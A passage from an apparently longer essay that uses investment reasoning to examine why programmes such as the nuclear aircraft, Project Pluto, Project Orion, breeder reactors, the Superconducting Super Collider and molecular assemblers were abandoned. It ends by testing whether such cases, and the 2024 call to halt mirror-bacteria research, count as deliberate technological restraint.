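A rival technology can make a programme a bad investment even if the engineering is going well. In the invented example from the investment models, a sponsor with five years to go and a payoff of 40 needs a 15% chance of success to break even. If a missile then enters service that can do most of the same work, finishing the aircraft would add only 10, and the sponsor would need a 61% chance.

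A long development path makes a project more likely to be overtaken because competing technologies have more time to mature. In Majd and Pindyck's model, the arrival of the missile would be one of the random shocks to the value of the finished project. So a long path can help end a programme even when the sponsor is patient and has plenty of money.

Having a replacement also makes it much easier politically to cancel a project. Kennedy was putting more money into missiles and submarines when he cancelled the nuclear aircraft, so he did not have to tell Congress that the United States would go without a way to strike distant targets.

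### Project Pluto, 1957 to 1964

Project Pluto was an effort to build a missile powered by a nuclear ramjet. In a ramjet, the vehicle's forward speed forces air in at the front, and heat expands the air so that it rushes out the back and produces thrust. Pluto would have used a reactor to heat the air. Rockets would have launched the missile, which would have started its reactor far from populated areas and then cruised until it was ordered to attack.

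The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California had to make a compact reactor that could run at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, hot enough to melt the metals in most jet engines. The Coors Porcelain Company supplied parts that could withstand the heat. The designers then had to show that the reactor worked on the ground, build a version for flight, fit it to a missile and fly it. To imitate flight in the ground tests, engineers forced about a ton of hot air through the reactor every second, using compressed air stored in 25 miles of oil-well pipe.

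Pluto's reactor tests succeeded. The laboratory ran its first reactor for a few seconds on 14 May 1961. Three years later it ran a larger one at full power for five minutes, producing 513 megawatts and the equivalent of more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. The AEC and the Air Force cancelled Pluto on 1 July 1964, within weeks of the full-power test. A fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where the tests took place, puts the total cost at $260 million.

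Technical failure therefore cannot explain the decision, although the missile itself had no final design and had never flown. According to *SLAM*, an undated history of contractor Chance Vought's missile, the next steps would have been detailed design and flight tests. The sponsors stopped after a fairly cheap stage and before a much more expensive one, when a sponsor who learns from each stage would be expected to reconsider. Later cruise missiles used much of the programme's guidance technology, but that benefit came after the programme ended and did not help pay for Pluto.

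The Nevada fact sheet gives two reasons for cancelling Pluto. Some in the military feared it would harm America's allies, because a large missile flying low and fast would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path" before it dropped any bombs. And the Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could carry out the same missions. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that no defence of the time could stop a ballistic missile.

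Testing was another difficulty. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* mentions that nobody had a satisfactory way to deal with a missile that went out of control. It gives one proposed version a range of 21,300 kilometres at low altitude, more than halfway round the Earth, and 182,000 kilometres higher up, so a faulty test missile would not soon have run out of fuel and come down in an empty area. Pluto's sponsors could postpone this problem while the engine stayed on its test stand, but not after the full-power test.

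There is less evidence that the United States also feared provoking the Soviet Union. *SLAM* attributes the cancellation to the Department of Defense and the State Department, which considered the missile "too provocative", and reports a widespread belief that the Soviets would feel compelled to build one too. The Nevada fact sheet does not mention this. Chapman University does call Pluto too provocative, but its example is a flight over allied countries.

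The timing suggests that Pluto was shelved mainly because of ballistic missiles. Pluto would have been dangerous to allies, difficult to test and alarming to the Soviet Union even when the project began in 1957. The biggest change by 1964 was that the Air Force had ballistic missiles in service that could hit the same targets. Attitudes to radiation had also changed as people learned more about fallout, so the danger probably counted for more than it had at first. But the government might have accepted the dangers, as governments accepted others in the same period, if it had still needed Pluto.

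### Project Orion, 1958 to 1965

Orion was a proposed spaceship that would have thrown nuclear bombs out behind it and ridden the explosions, with shock absorbers to protect the crew. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who worked on the project, explained its appeal in *Science* after it ended, in an article called *Death of a Project* (Dyson, 1965) that compared Orion with other rockets. A rocket's starting weight roughly triples each time the mission's total change of speed grows by an amount equal to the exhaust speed. Exhaust speed is limited to about 4 kilometres a second for a chemical rocket and 8 for one with a reactor. A mission that needs a total change of 16 kilometres a second therefore multiplies the weight by about 81 with chemical fuel and by 9 with a reactor. Orion could avoid the limit on exhaust speed because the hot debris from each bomb would touch the ship too briefly to do more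 than superficial damage.

Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the idea of propelling a spacecraft with nuclear explosions in 1955. A group under Theodore Taylor at General Atomic began serious work in 1958. They had to establish the physics, test components and models, find a government body willing to let them explode bombs, and then build and fly a ship. They completed designs for a ship that could carry eight people and 100 tons to Mars and back, with Saturn rockets to lift it into space.

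Project Orion cost $10 million over seven years, about a hundredth of the cost of the nuclear aircraft. Most of that paid for theory, design and laboratory tests. The group also flew small models powered by ordinary explosives. According to the San Diego Reader, the first two broke up and the third rose about 100 feet. No nuclear explosion ever drove an Orion vehicle of any size. Dyson wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the technical findings, but this is limited evidence that they were correct, because the basic facts were secret until October 1964, three months before the project ended.

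Orion struggled to find a sponsor from the beginning. Its first was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the Department of Defense that did not yet insist on a military purpose. ARPA dropped the project in 1960. Taylor went to the Air Force, which could legally fund only military work, so every year its officials had to justify a ship for exploring the planets as a weapon. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and his research chief Harold Brown were not persuaded and refused to let the project grow. In 1964 the Air Force announced that it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA had awarded a small study contract the year before, but in December it declined to go further.

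Dyson held four groups responsible, and thought that all of them had acted from good motives:

- The heads of the Department of Defense saw another Air Force extravagance of the kind they had a duty to stop. Dyson named the nuclear aircraft as an earlier one.
- NASA's leaders at first stayed away from a secret military project. By 1964 they mainly wanted to keep the space programme popular, and an official who thought of Orion would imagine a shipload of bombs going off together and destroying half of Florida.
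- The people who promoted a nuclear test ban mostly had never heard of Orion. Some of the president's science advisers had, but they met it as an Air Force plan for large military operations in space.
- Scientists did nothing to save it. They cared more about instruments than rockets, and a few billion dollars for a ship that might reach Jupiter in 15 years had little appeal to someone who had just been refused a half-million-dollar telescope.

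The scientists' attitude comes closest to Maas's explanation. According to Dyson, they thought the benefit was distant and doubtful, and preferred to spend the money on something that would give results sooner.

Other accounts put more weight on the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The Wire calls geopolitics Orion's death-knell, and Dyson told Retro Report that the treaty "meant death to Orion". He still testified to the Senate in its favour. In a recorded interview, *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he recalls that when he had to choose between the two, he "clearly chose the test ban".

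The treaty alone was enough to keep Orion from flying, since the ship could not move without nuclear explosions, but it does not fully explain why the research ended when it did. ARPA had dropped the project three years before the treaty, and the Department of Defense had already been refusing to expand it. NASA's first contract dates from the year of the treaty, and work continued for more than a year after it. A sponsor with a strong reason to go to the planets could have kept a design team going for little more than $1 million a year while it sought an exception to the treaty. Orion had no such sponsor and was much less likely to find one after 1963. Without the treaty the project might have lasted longer, but NASA would still have feared a public disaster.

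### What the Soviet Union did to these decisions

The fear that a rival would finish first affected all three programmes in different ways. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Representative Melvin Price of the Joint Committee urged Eisenhower to speed up the nuclear aircraft. The Air Force also asked for an early flight, but Eisenhower agreed with his advisers, who recommended developing better materials first. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets had already flown a nuclear-powered bomber, and newspapers accused the government of moving too slowly. Eisenhower replied that there was no reliable evidence for the report, and he did not change the programme. The following summer York removed every target date for flight.

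Soviet competition therefore helped the programme's supporters more than it influenced the people who could cancel it. It may also have made the engineering worse, if the wish to be first encouraged the short cuts that York complained about. Idaho National Laboratory points out that even the supporters did not expect the 1963 aircraft to be fit for combat. They valued it mostly for its psychological effect. Losing the race would have embarrassed the United States but not left it defenceless, because its missiles could still have reached their targets.

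If the account in *SLAM* is right, competition with the Soviet Union was a reason to stop Pluto. Building the missile would have encouraged the Soviets to build one too, and neither country had a defence against it. The American lead would have lasted only until the Soviets caught up. Orion began as a direct response to Sputnik, but by the early 1960s the president's science advisers were trying to stop the arms race from spreading to new places. That argument was easier to make because Orion had no Soviet competitor, so the United States could hold back from military operations in space without falling behind.

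### Scoring the programmes

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence above. Each programme ended for more than one reason, so the causes listed are the most likely ones.

| Programme | Length of path | Uncertainty of payoff | Interim revenue | Likeliest cause of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion | Long: 15 years without a nuclear flight | High: doubts about both performance and military need | None | Ballistic missiles and other rivals, combined with poor expected performance |
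| Project Pluto | Long: 7 years to a full-power ground test, with flight tests still to come | Moderate: the reactor worked, but its military value was falling | None | Ballistic missiles, with the danger to allies making the choice easier |
| Project Orion | Long: 7 years of study, with the ship still to build | High: no nuclear test and no agreed mission | None | No sponsor with a mission, and a test ban that made one harder to find |

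All three programmes fit Maas's description, but so did the early ballistic missile programme in some respects. It started at about the same time as the nuclear aircraft, took years to produce a weapon that could cross continents, and also relied on government money. The government continued it, and the missiles then helped to end two of the programmes in the table. A long development path and a lack of revenue therefore cannot explain why the missiles survived and the nuclear aircraft did not. The payoff explains more of the difference, because by 1960 the Pentagon knew how it could use a ballistic missile but still could not say how it would use a nuclear aircraft.

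## What happened to civilian programmes with nothing to sell on the way?

The nuclear aircraft, Pluto and Orion all depended at some stage on military money, and their sponsors were always concerned about the Soviet Union. Civilian programmes show how long, unprofitable development fares when competing with an enemy's weapons is not the main reason for the work. Most governments that developed breeder reactors gave up after decades of spending. Congress funded about a fifth of a giant particle accelerator before cancelling it. Molecular assemblers, the technology Joy feared most, never had a large programme.

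### How a breeder makes fuel

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239, a usable reactor fuel, within days of absorbing a neutron. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, trace six countries' attempts to make reactor fuel this way.

Ordinary reactors also make some plutonium, but less than the fuel they use up, whereas a breeder makes more. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases about three neutrons, and one of them has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. If uranium-238 absorbs more than one of the others, on average, the amount of fuel grows. Designers therefore surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium to catch the neutrons that leak out. They also keep the neutrons moving fast, because plutonium releases more of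 them when a fast neutron splits it.

This rules out cooling the core with water, which slows neutrons down. Every large breeder so far has used liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. To make steam, the sodium has to pass its heat to water through thin metal, and a leak there can start a fire. The operator also needs a reprocessing plant to extract the new plutonium and a factory to turn it into fuel. The American development path went through increasingly large reactors, from 62.5 megawatts of heat to 400, then 975 at Clinch River in Tennessee, and finally a full-size commercial prototype.

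### The uranium shortage that did not come

A breeder reactor can get up to about a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium as an ordinary reactor can, but that matters much only if uranium is expensive. In 1944, when Enrico Fermi and his colleagues first discussed breeders, nobody knew whether there was enough uranium even for weapons. Thirty years later the AEC projected that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2008, more than twice what it thought American uranium could support in ordinary reactors. The country had about 100 gigawatts in 2008. By then prospectors had found far more uranium than the early planners expected, and apart from two spikes the price had stayed below $50 a kilogram.

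Even a large rise in the price of uranium would not have helped breeders much. According to Cochran and colleagues, uranium at $130 a kilogram adds about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of electricity. A breeder costs at least 25% more to build than an ordinary reactor, which adds about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. So even if a breeder's fuel were free, uranium would have to cost around $560 a kilogram before the fuel savings covered the extra construction cost. In practice, reprocessing is expensive, and demonstration breeders have typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as ordinary reactors.

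Engineers could learn whether a breeder worked by building one, but not what uranium would cost in 2010. In Pindyck's terms, the uranium price was an outside uncertainty, which makes waiting more valuable. One critic in the British debate made almost the same argument. He did not expect uranium to run out suddenly, and thought there would be "plenty of time to identify the trend".

### Clinch River, 1972 to 1983

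Clinch River was meant to show that a breeder could supply electricity to the grid. In September 1972 the AEC put its cost at $699 million, of which the government would pay $422 million and electric utilities the rest. By the time the designers had detailed plans in 1974, the estimate was $1.7 billion. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) gave a figure of $3.6 billion, which did not include the plutonium to fuel the reactor. A year later the estimate was over $4 billion.

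The utilities had promised a fixed sum plus interest, so the government bore nearly all of the increase in cost. Based on the figures in Cochran and colleagues, the utilities' share fell from about 40% to less than 10%. *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, puts the final share at 3%. On either figure, the companies that were expected to buy breeders eventually had little of their own money at risk.

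President Carter tried to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor project in 1977. Three years earlier India had exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from its own breeder programme, and Carter did not want other countries to follow. He suspended the reactor's licensing, but Congress kept funding it, and the project's managers kept ordering components and storing them. President Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981. The following year, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982), the Senate voted 49 to 48 to restore the project's funding.

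The project's cost turned people against it who had not been swayed by the danger of nuclear proliferation. In a 1982 study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Henry Sokolski calculated that uranium would have to cost nearly 18 times its price at the time for breeders to break even. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's reactor work, responded with a plan to raise $1 billion from private investors. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) describes the plan to borrow most of this and raise about $150 million by selling shares in the project. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, and the project ended.

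Cochran and colleagues doubt that reactor safety was the main reason. They give more weight to the risk of weapons proliferation and to a growing belief that breeders would be neither needed nor competitive for decades. The timing suggests the economic argument was decisive, since Congress had kept paying for years despite knowing about the proliferation risk.

### The countries that stopped and the countries that went on

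Britain reached the same decision more slowly. By 1984 it had spent £2.4 billion on breeders, and the head of its atomic energy authority, Peter Hirsch, hoped for commercial stations from about 2015. A parliamentary committee worked out that the country was roughly halfway through a 60-year programme, with another £3.3 billion to spend. In 1988 the government cut the annual budget from £105 million to £10 million.

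France went furthest with breeder reactors. Its Superphénix, which first supplied power to the grid in 1986, was the only breeder of full commercial size that had been built when Cochran and colleagues wrote. It cost about $14 billion in 2007 dollars. It was shut down for more than half of its eleven-year working life and produced less than 7% of the electricity it could have. The government abandoned it in 1998. Japan's Monju had a sodium fire in 1995, soon after it started up, and the government eventually decided to dismantle it. Breeders could sell electricity once they were running, but they broke down too often to earn much.

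Russia continued its breeder programme. Its BN-600 reactor has run since 1980, although it had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires. Russia has since added the larger BN-800. Cochran and colleagues attribute the BN-600's fairly good output to its operators' willingness to keep running it despite the fires. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of their history, does not share their pessimism about breeders.

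India started building its Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor in 2004 and planned to have a chain reaction by 2010. Down To Earth's *One step closer* reports that the reactor achieved one on 6 April 2026. M. V. Ramana, a physicist who has long studied the Indian programme, told the magazine that taking 22 years instead of six was "an indication that these reactors are quite complicated". According to Aaj Tak's *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान*, the operator said in September 2026 that it expected to complete the reactor by March 2027.

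India's patience with breeder reactors makes sense given its resources. The country has little uranium and a lot of thorium, which a reactor must convert into another form of uranium before it can be used as fuel, as NDTV's *India Enters New Nuclear Era As Kalpakkam Reactor Attains Criticality* (2026) explains. Breeders are the second stage of a three-stage plan to do that. The United States never faced the uranium shortage it had expected, but India's shortage was real enough for a government that did not want to depend on imports. India may also have a military motive. It refused to put its breeders under international inspection, and Cochran and colleagues calculate that the new reactor could make enough plutonium for 20 to 30 weapons a year.

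China is at an earlier stage. It connected a small experimental fast reactor to the grid in 2011, and 24 Chasa's *Китай е завършил предварителния дизайн на първия в страната бърз реактор* reports that its national nuclear company has completed the preliminary design of a 1.2-gigawatt commercial one.

The countries that stopped knew that others were continuing. Fermi had predicted in 1945 that whoever developed a breeder first would have "a great competitive advantage in atomic energy", but by the 1980s the fear of falling behind had little influence. A Russian breeder would generate electricity in Russia, and Americans could keep buying cheap uranium. In terms of the earlier example with a rival, losing this race did the loser almost no damage. If breeders ever became profitable, a country that had waited might also be able to buy the design, as China considered doing with Russian reactors.

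The people and institutions that wanted these programmes remained after they were abandoned. After Clinch River, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois received federal money for a decade to develop another breeder design, until Congress ended the project in 1994. In 2006 the Bush administration revived fast reactors as a way to burn nuclear waste, and the Obama administration dropped most of that plan in 2009. The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors*, an industry account, describes renewed American funding for fast reactors, including a design called Natrium. In Japan, closing the breeder programme completely would have undermined the case for an expensive reprocessing plant, so for years the government instead cut the programme's budget and postponed its target date.

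### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the United States began to build south of Dallas, Texas. It would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile ring and made them collide. Physicists hoped to learn about the basic constituents of matter from the debris. The protons would first have passed through four smaller accelerators, the last twice the size of any existing accelerator.

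The collider would have had nothing to sell even when it was finished. Its payoff was knowledge, so its value to the sponsor was whatever Congress thought that knowledge was worth. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993) predicted no direct benefit to national security and described any practical uses as unpredictable. Some physicists were unimpressed too. *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society, quotes the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson on the "almost complete irrelevance" of particle physics to real life and to the rest of science.

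The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $4 billion in 1984 to $5.3 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in January 1991 (GAO, *Federal Research*, 1991). In June 1993 a GAO director, Rezendes, told Congress that the cost would certainly exceed $11 billion. His testimony, *Federal Research* (1993), shows that the 1991 estimate had left out $1.2 billion of known costs, including $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions. The planned completion date had slipped from 1996 to 1999, and then to about 2003.

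Part of the increase came from trying to save money. The Clinton administration proposed to spend less each year and finish three years later, which would add at least $1.6 billion to the total. The project's laboratory calculated that with $650 million a year from the federal government, the work would take 18 months longer than planned and cost an extra $570 million. With $550 million a year it would never finish, because overheads and inflation would use up most of the money after 2000. The administration projected $551 million for 1995. Energy officials replied that managers could reorganise the work to fit a smaller budget, but only up to a point.

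In the invented example of a 15-year programme, a long path was most damaging when every extra year needed a full budget. The collider had a similar problem because its staff and buildings cost money even when construction was slow. A sponsor that slows a programme to keep its options open may reach the same result much later.

The Department of Energy wanted $1.7 billion from other countries for the Superconducting Super Collider, but had received about $15 million by December 1992. On 24 June 1993, the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to end the project (AIP, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993). Negotiators from the two chambers restored the money, but on 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send its negotiators back with instructions to kill the collider (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). The $640 million meant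 for another year of construction went towards closing it down. Clinton signed the bill, but called the decision "a serious loss" for physics (Deseret News, *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project*, 1993).

Few members of Congress thought the science was bad. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, called it "good science" that the country could not afford. *Looking Back* (1993), an American Institute of Physics appraisal written days after the vote, points to pressure to cut the budget deficit, poor accounting at the laboratory and the large number of new members. Of the 113 newcomers who voted, 81 opposed the collider.

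The same Congress continued to fund the space station, which had many of the same problems. AIP attributes this to the station supporting far more jobs, spread over more of the country. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Maas's claim, because both projects had long development paths and no interim revenue, yet the station survived.

Competition from Europe did not save the collider either. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning the Large Hadron Collider, with about a third of the American machine's collision energy. Some supporters of the American project warned about losing scientific leadership, but physicists publish their results, so Americans would learn what CERN discovered, and they could also join in. APS considers CERN's collider the biggest beneficiary of the cancellation, because American physicists successfully lobbied for a larger part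 in it. They shared in the discovery of the Higgs boson there in 2012. The European plan may have made cancellation easier to accept, as missiles did for the nuclear aircraft, although AIP's appraisal does not list it as a reason.

Physicists are still interested in colliders of this size. In 2025 CERN published a feasibility study for a new one in a tunnel about 91 kilometres around, slightly longer than the American ring would have been.

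### Are nearly finished projects safe?

GAO's *Federal Research* (April 1992) told Congress that continued funding of the Super Collider would become more likely as the investment grew and construction advanced, even if costs rose and foreign money did not arrive. Congress cancelled the project eighteen months later. In the investment models, a sponsor needs less and less reason to continue as a project nears completion, because less money remains to be spent. GAO's prediction resembles that result, but the remaining cost of both large American projects was growing.

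| Project | Date | Already spent or provided | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River | End of 1980 | About $1 billion | About $2.2 billion |
| Clinch River | September 1983 | $1.66 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Super Collider | April 1992 | $1.3 billion | About $7 billion |
| Super Collider | October 1993 | About $2 billion | More than $9 billion |

The Clinch River figures come from GAO, and inflation could account for the increase between them. The 1992 figure for the Super Collider is the official estimate minus what Congress had already provided. Adding the $1.2 billion that the estimate left out brings it to a little over $8 billion, still less than the project needed a year and a half later. The remaining cost of neither project was falling in a way that would give a rational sponsor reason to continue.

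The Mirror Fusion Test Facility is a harder case because it was abandoned after it was finished. Built at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, it was designed to test one way of confining a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Magnetic fields at the two ends of a long chamber would reflect escaping particles back towards the middle. The staff completed the $372 million facility in February 1986, and the Department of Energy mothballed it at once, before it had run any experiments. Fusion research as a whole survived, but the department's budget for it was shrinking, and the department preferred to spend what was left on the doughnut-shaped tokamak, which had given better results. Running the mirror experiments would have cost money every year, and their results were worth much less once the department had backed another design.

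Germany similarly completed a breeder reactor at Kalkar in 1985 and gave it up in 1991 without ever starting it. The Fast Flux Test Facility, an American test reactor, lost its main purpose when Congress cancelled Clinch River in 1983 but kept running until April 1992. Finishing construction seems to give a project some protection, since running a machine usually costs much less than building it, but it does not help much when the sponsor no longer wants the results.

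### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that would build products atom by atom. Each machine, called an assembler, would move a reactive molecule to a chosen place on the product, let it bond there, and then repeat the process with another molecule. If assemblers could also copy themselves, a few could soon multiply into a factory's worth.

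Nobody knew whether the idea would work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his design did not use such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that guide chemical reactions. Congress asked for an expert review, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee accepted that theoretical calculations about these systems were possible, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems could perform, how fast or accurately they would work, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could back up the theory with experiments.

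The following year Battelle, a large American research organisation, and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published a development path called *Productive Nanosystems* (2007). Researchers would first build precise structures from molecules that fold or fit together by themselves, such as proteins and DNA. They would then make simple programmable machines that work in liquid, like those in cells, and join small molecules into materials stronger than biological ones. Those machines would make parts for better ones. Eventually the machines would work without liquid, and large numbers of them could work together to make large products.

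President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work with matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres. That covered a great deal of existing materials science, chemistry and electronics, and researchers in those fields could promise results much sooner than anyone working on Drexler's assemblers. The initiative has since spent more than $40 billion, very little of it on assemblers. Because no government or company ever began a large assembler programme, this is closer to a technology that was never pursued than to one that was abandoned.

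Joy had expected commercial profits to drive the development of assemblers too. Companies now profit from coatings, sunscreens, battery materials and computer chips with features a few nanometres across. But making a better sunscreen does not solve any of the problems of building an assembler, or require solving them.

As of 2026 nobody has built one, but the first stage of the 2007 path has gone very well. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and companies are trying to turn such proteins into drugs and vaccines.

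### Interim products on and off the path

Interim revenue sustains a programme only if work on the product is also work towards the final goal. In the invented 15-year programme, a product that brought in 1.5 a year against spending of 1 gave the sponsor a yearly profit of 0.5 and no financial reason to stop. That assumed the same spending paid for both the product and progress towards the final goal.

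Now suppose the product needs separate work, which also costs 1 a year. The product still makes a profit of 0.5, but the sponsor keeps that profit whether or not it continues the long programme. The programme still costs 1 a year and needs a 79% chance of success, as it would with no revenue. The extra income may make the sponsor more patient, but it doesn't give the sponsor a reason to spend the money on this goal rather than another.

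Building ordinary nuclear reactors did little to advance the breeder. Their used fuel supplied plutonium for the first breeders, and planners expected their growing numbers to use up the cheap uranium. But improving ordinary reactors taught engineers little about handling liquid sodium, and it made the breeder's main competitor cheaper and more reliable. The nuclear industry could earn good money for decades without getting closer to a breeder that a utility would want to buy.

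A product can also give its seller a reason to develop a technology only part of the way. Someone who sells a protein-based drug has a good reason to design better proteins, which is the first step towards an assembler. The second step, a programmable machine that builds other materials, would do little for the drug, so the seller may have no commercial reason to take it. With computer chips, by contrast, each generation has for decades sold well enough to pay for the tools to make the next.

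One way to tell the two kinds of product apart is to ask whether the problem a company must solve to make its next version more profitable is also the next problem on the way to the final goal. The answer can change as the work advances, and the question applies to chatbots and more advanced AI as much as to sunscreen and assemblers. When the two problems differ, a field can attract enormous investment while the technology that people feared or hoped for receives almost none of it.

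## When is a shelved programme a case of restraint?

Congress cancelled the Super Collider mainly because it cost too much, and most governments gave up breeder reactors largely because uranium stayed cheap. Neither decision meant giving up something the sponsor still wanted at the price. A critic of Maas could say the same of most abandoned technologies and argue that dropping a poor investment is not restraint.

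The objection is especially strong for programmes with the three features, because those features also help make a programme a poor investment. A search for abandoned technologies with all three would mostly find ones that nobody much wanted by the time they were abandoned. It could easily miss a technology that somebody wanted badly and gave up anyway.

### Forgotten projects and misread motives

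Maas replies in his Verfassungsblog essay that everyone notices dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, but few people remember proposals that nobody built. Some of those proposals left no public record, so his own list may be too short.

Maas also thinks that when a state gives up a powerful technology out of fear or principle, later observers may misread its motives. They may conclude that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He accepts that some sponsors did think a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He claims only that "in a few cases" restraint seems to have come from genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

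He is probably right about forgotten projects, but this doesn't help his argument much. Sponsors also dropped projects because they were bad ideas, and probably far more of the forgotten projects are of that kind. Finding all the forgotten projects would make the list longer without necessarily raising the proportion that involved restraint.

His point about motives is stronger. An official who ends a programme because it frightens him may still tell the legislature that it costs too much, since that is easier to defend. Fear can also make a technology look unworkable, because if opponents block the early experiments, historians later find no evidence that it works. Conversely, a government that has run out of money may prefer to say that it acted on principle.

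### The electric car as a disputed example

A reader who replied to Maas's essay online found it very implausible that early electric cars declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine. The reader argued that batteries had not kept up with the combustion engine until recent advances in lithium-ion cells, and that battery energy density had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. They asked whether anyone could put a comparable number on the effect of masculinity.

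According to another reply, buyers saw electric cars as feminine partly because the cars made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand. The engineering had therefore helped to create the image, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

Later history favours the battery explanation. Electric cars came back once batteries had improved, without anyone first having to change drivers' ideas about masculinity. But even if Maas is right about taste, this is a poor example of restraint. Drivers who preferred petrol cars were buying what they wanted, not avoiding electric cars for fear of harm, and electric cars polluted the streets less. Maas lists the case as a delay rather than a deliberate refusal, but still includes it among his "candidate cases of technological restraint". He seems to have mistaken a technical limit for a choice, which is the reverse of the error he warns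 against.

### Resisting a temptation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This excludes poor investments, which lack substantial value, and ordinary self-protection, such as a general's decision to abandon a weapon that endangers his own troops.

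Few cases have qualified so far. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three that the group had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Nanotechnology and biological weapons were on a separate list of plausible cases that nobody had looked into. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a serious doubt about the three investigated cases. A technology may be worth a trillion dollars to the world but very little to the company or government deciding whether to build it. Because it was unclear who could have collected the value, the group could not tell whether the incentive to build was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

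The definition is also too narrow for the worst risks. If a technology could kill everyone, its builders would be among the victims, so under this definition giving it up would be self-protection rather than restraint. Someone studying restraint would still want to know how the builders were persuaded to stop, especially if they had doubted the danger at first.

A more workable test asks four questions about a shelved programme:

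- Was a sponsor willing to pay for the next step?
- Did informed people think the technology was feasible?
- Did those who stopped the work give harm as a reason at the time?
- Did the work resume when somebody dealt with the harm?

The question about sponsors excludes cases like Project Pluto, where people worried about the danger to allies but the Air Force no longer needed the missile. Asking for reasons given at the time guards against flattering explanations that people think of later. If work resumes once the harm has gone, people must still have wanted the technology, which is the best evidence that the harm held it back. But many harms never go away, so the question of whether work resumes once they do often has no answer.

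### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Evolution could not produce one, since it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. A laboratory might eventually make one by learning to build an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts and then repeating the process with mirror-image parts.

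Sponsors were willing to fund research on mirror life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to think of exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria emerged as a leading contender. The foundation made two awards that year for work on building mirror cells, totalling nearly $4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that Chinese and European public funders supported related research.

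In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise and destroy microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the body's defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the scientists had doubted the danger at first. Some had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala, who had given up the attempt the year before, according to The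 Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

They estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years. So informed people thought mirror bacteria were feasible, though not soon.

The scientists wanted to stop research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and to stop the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules by chemical synthesis. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, and researchers also use them as laboratory tools. Most work on synthetic cells could also continue.

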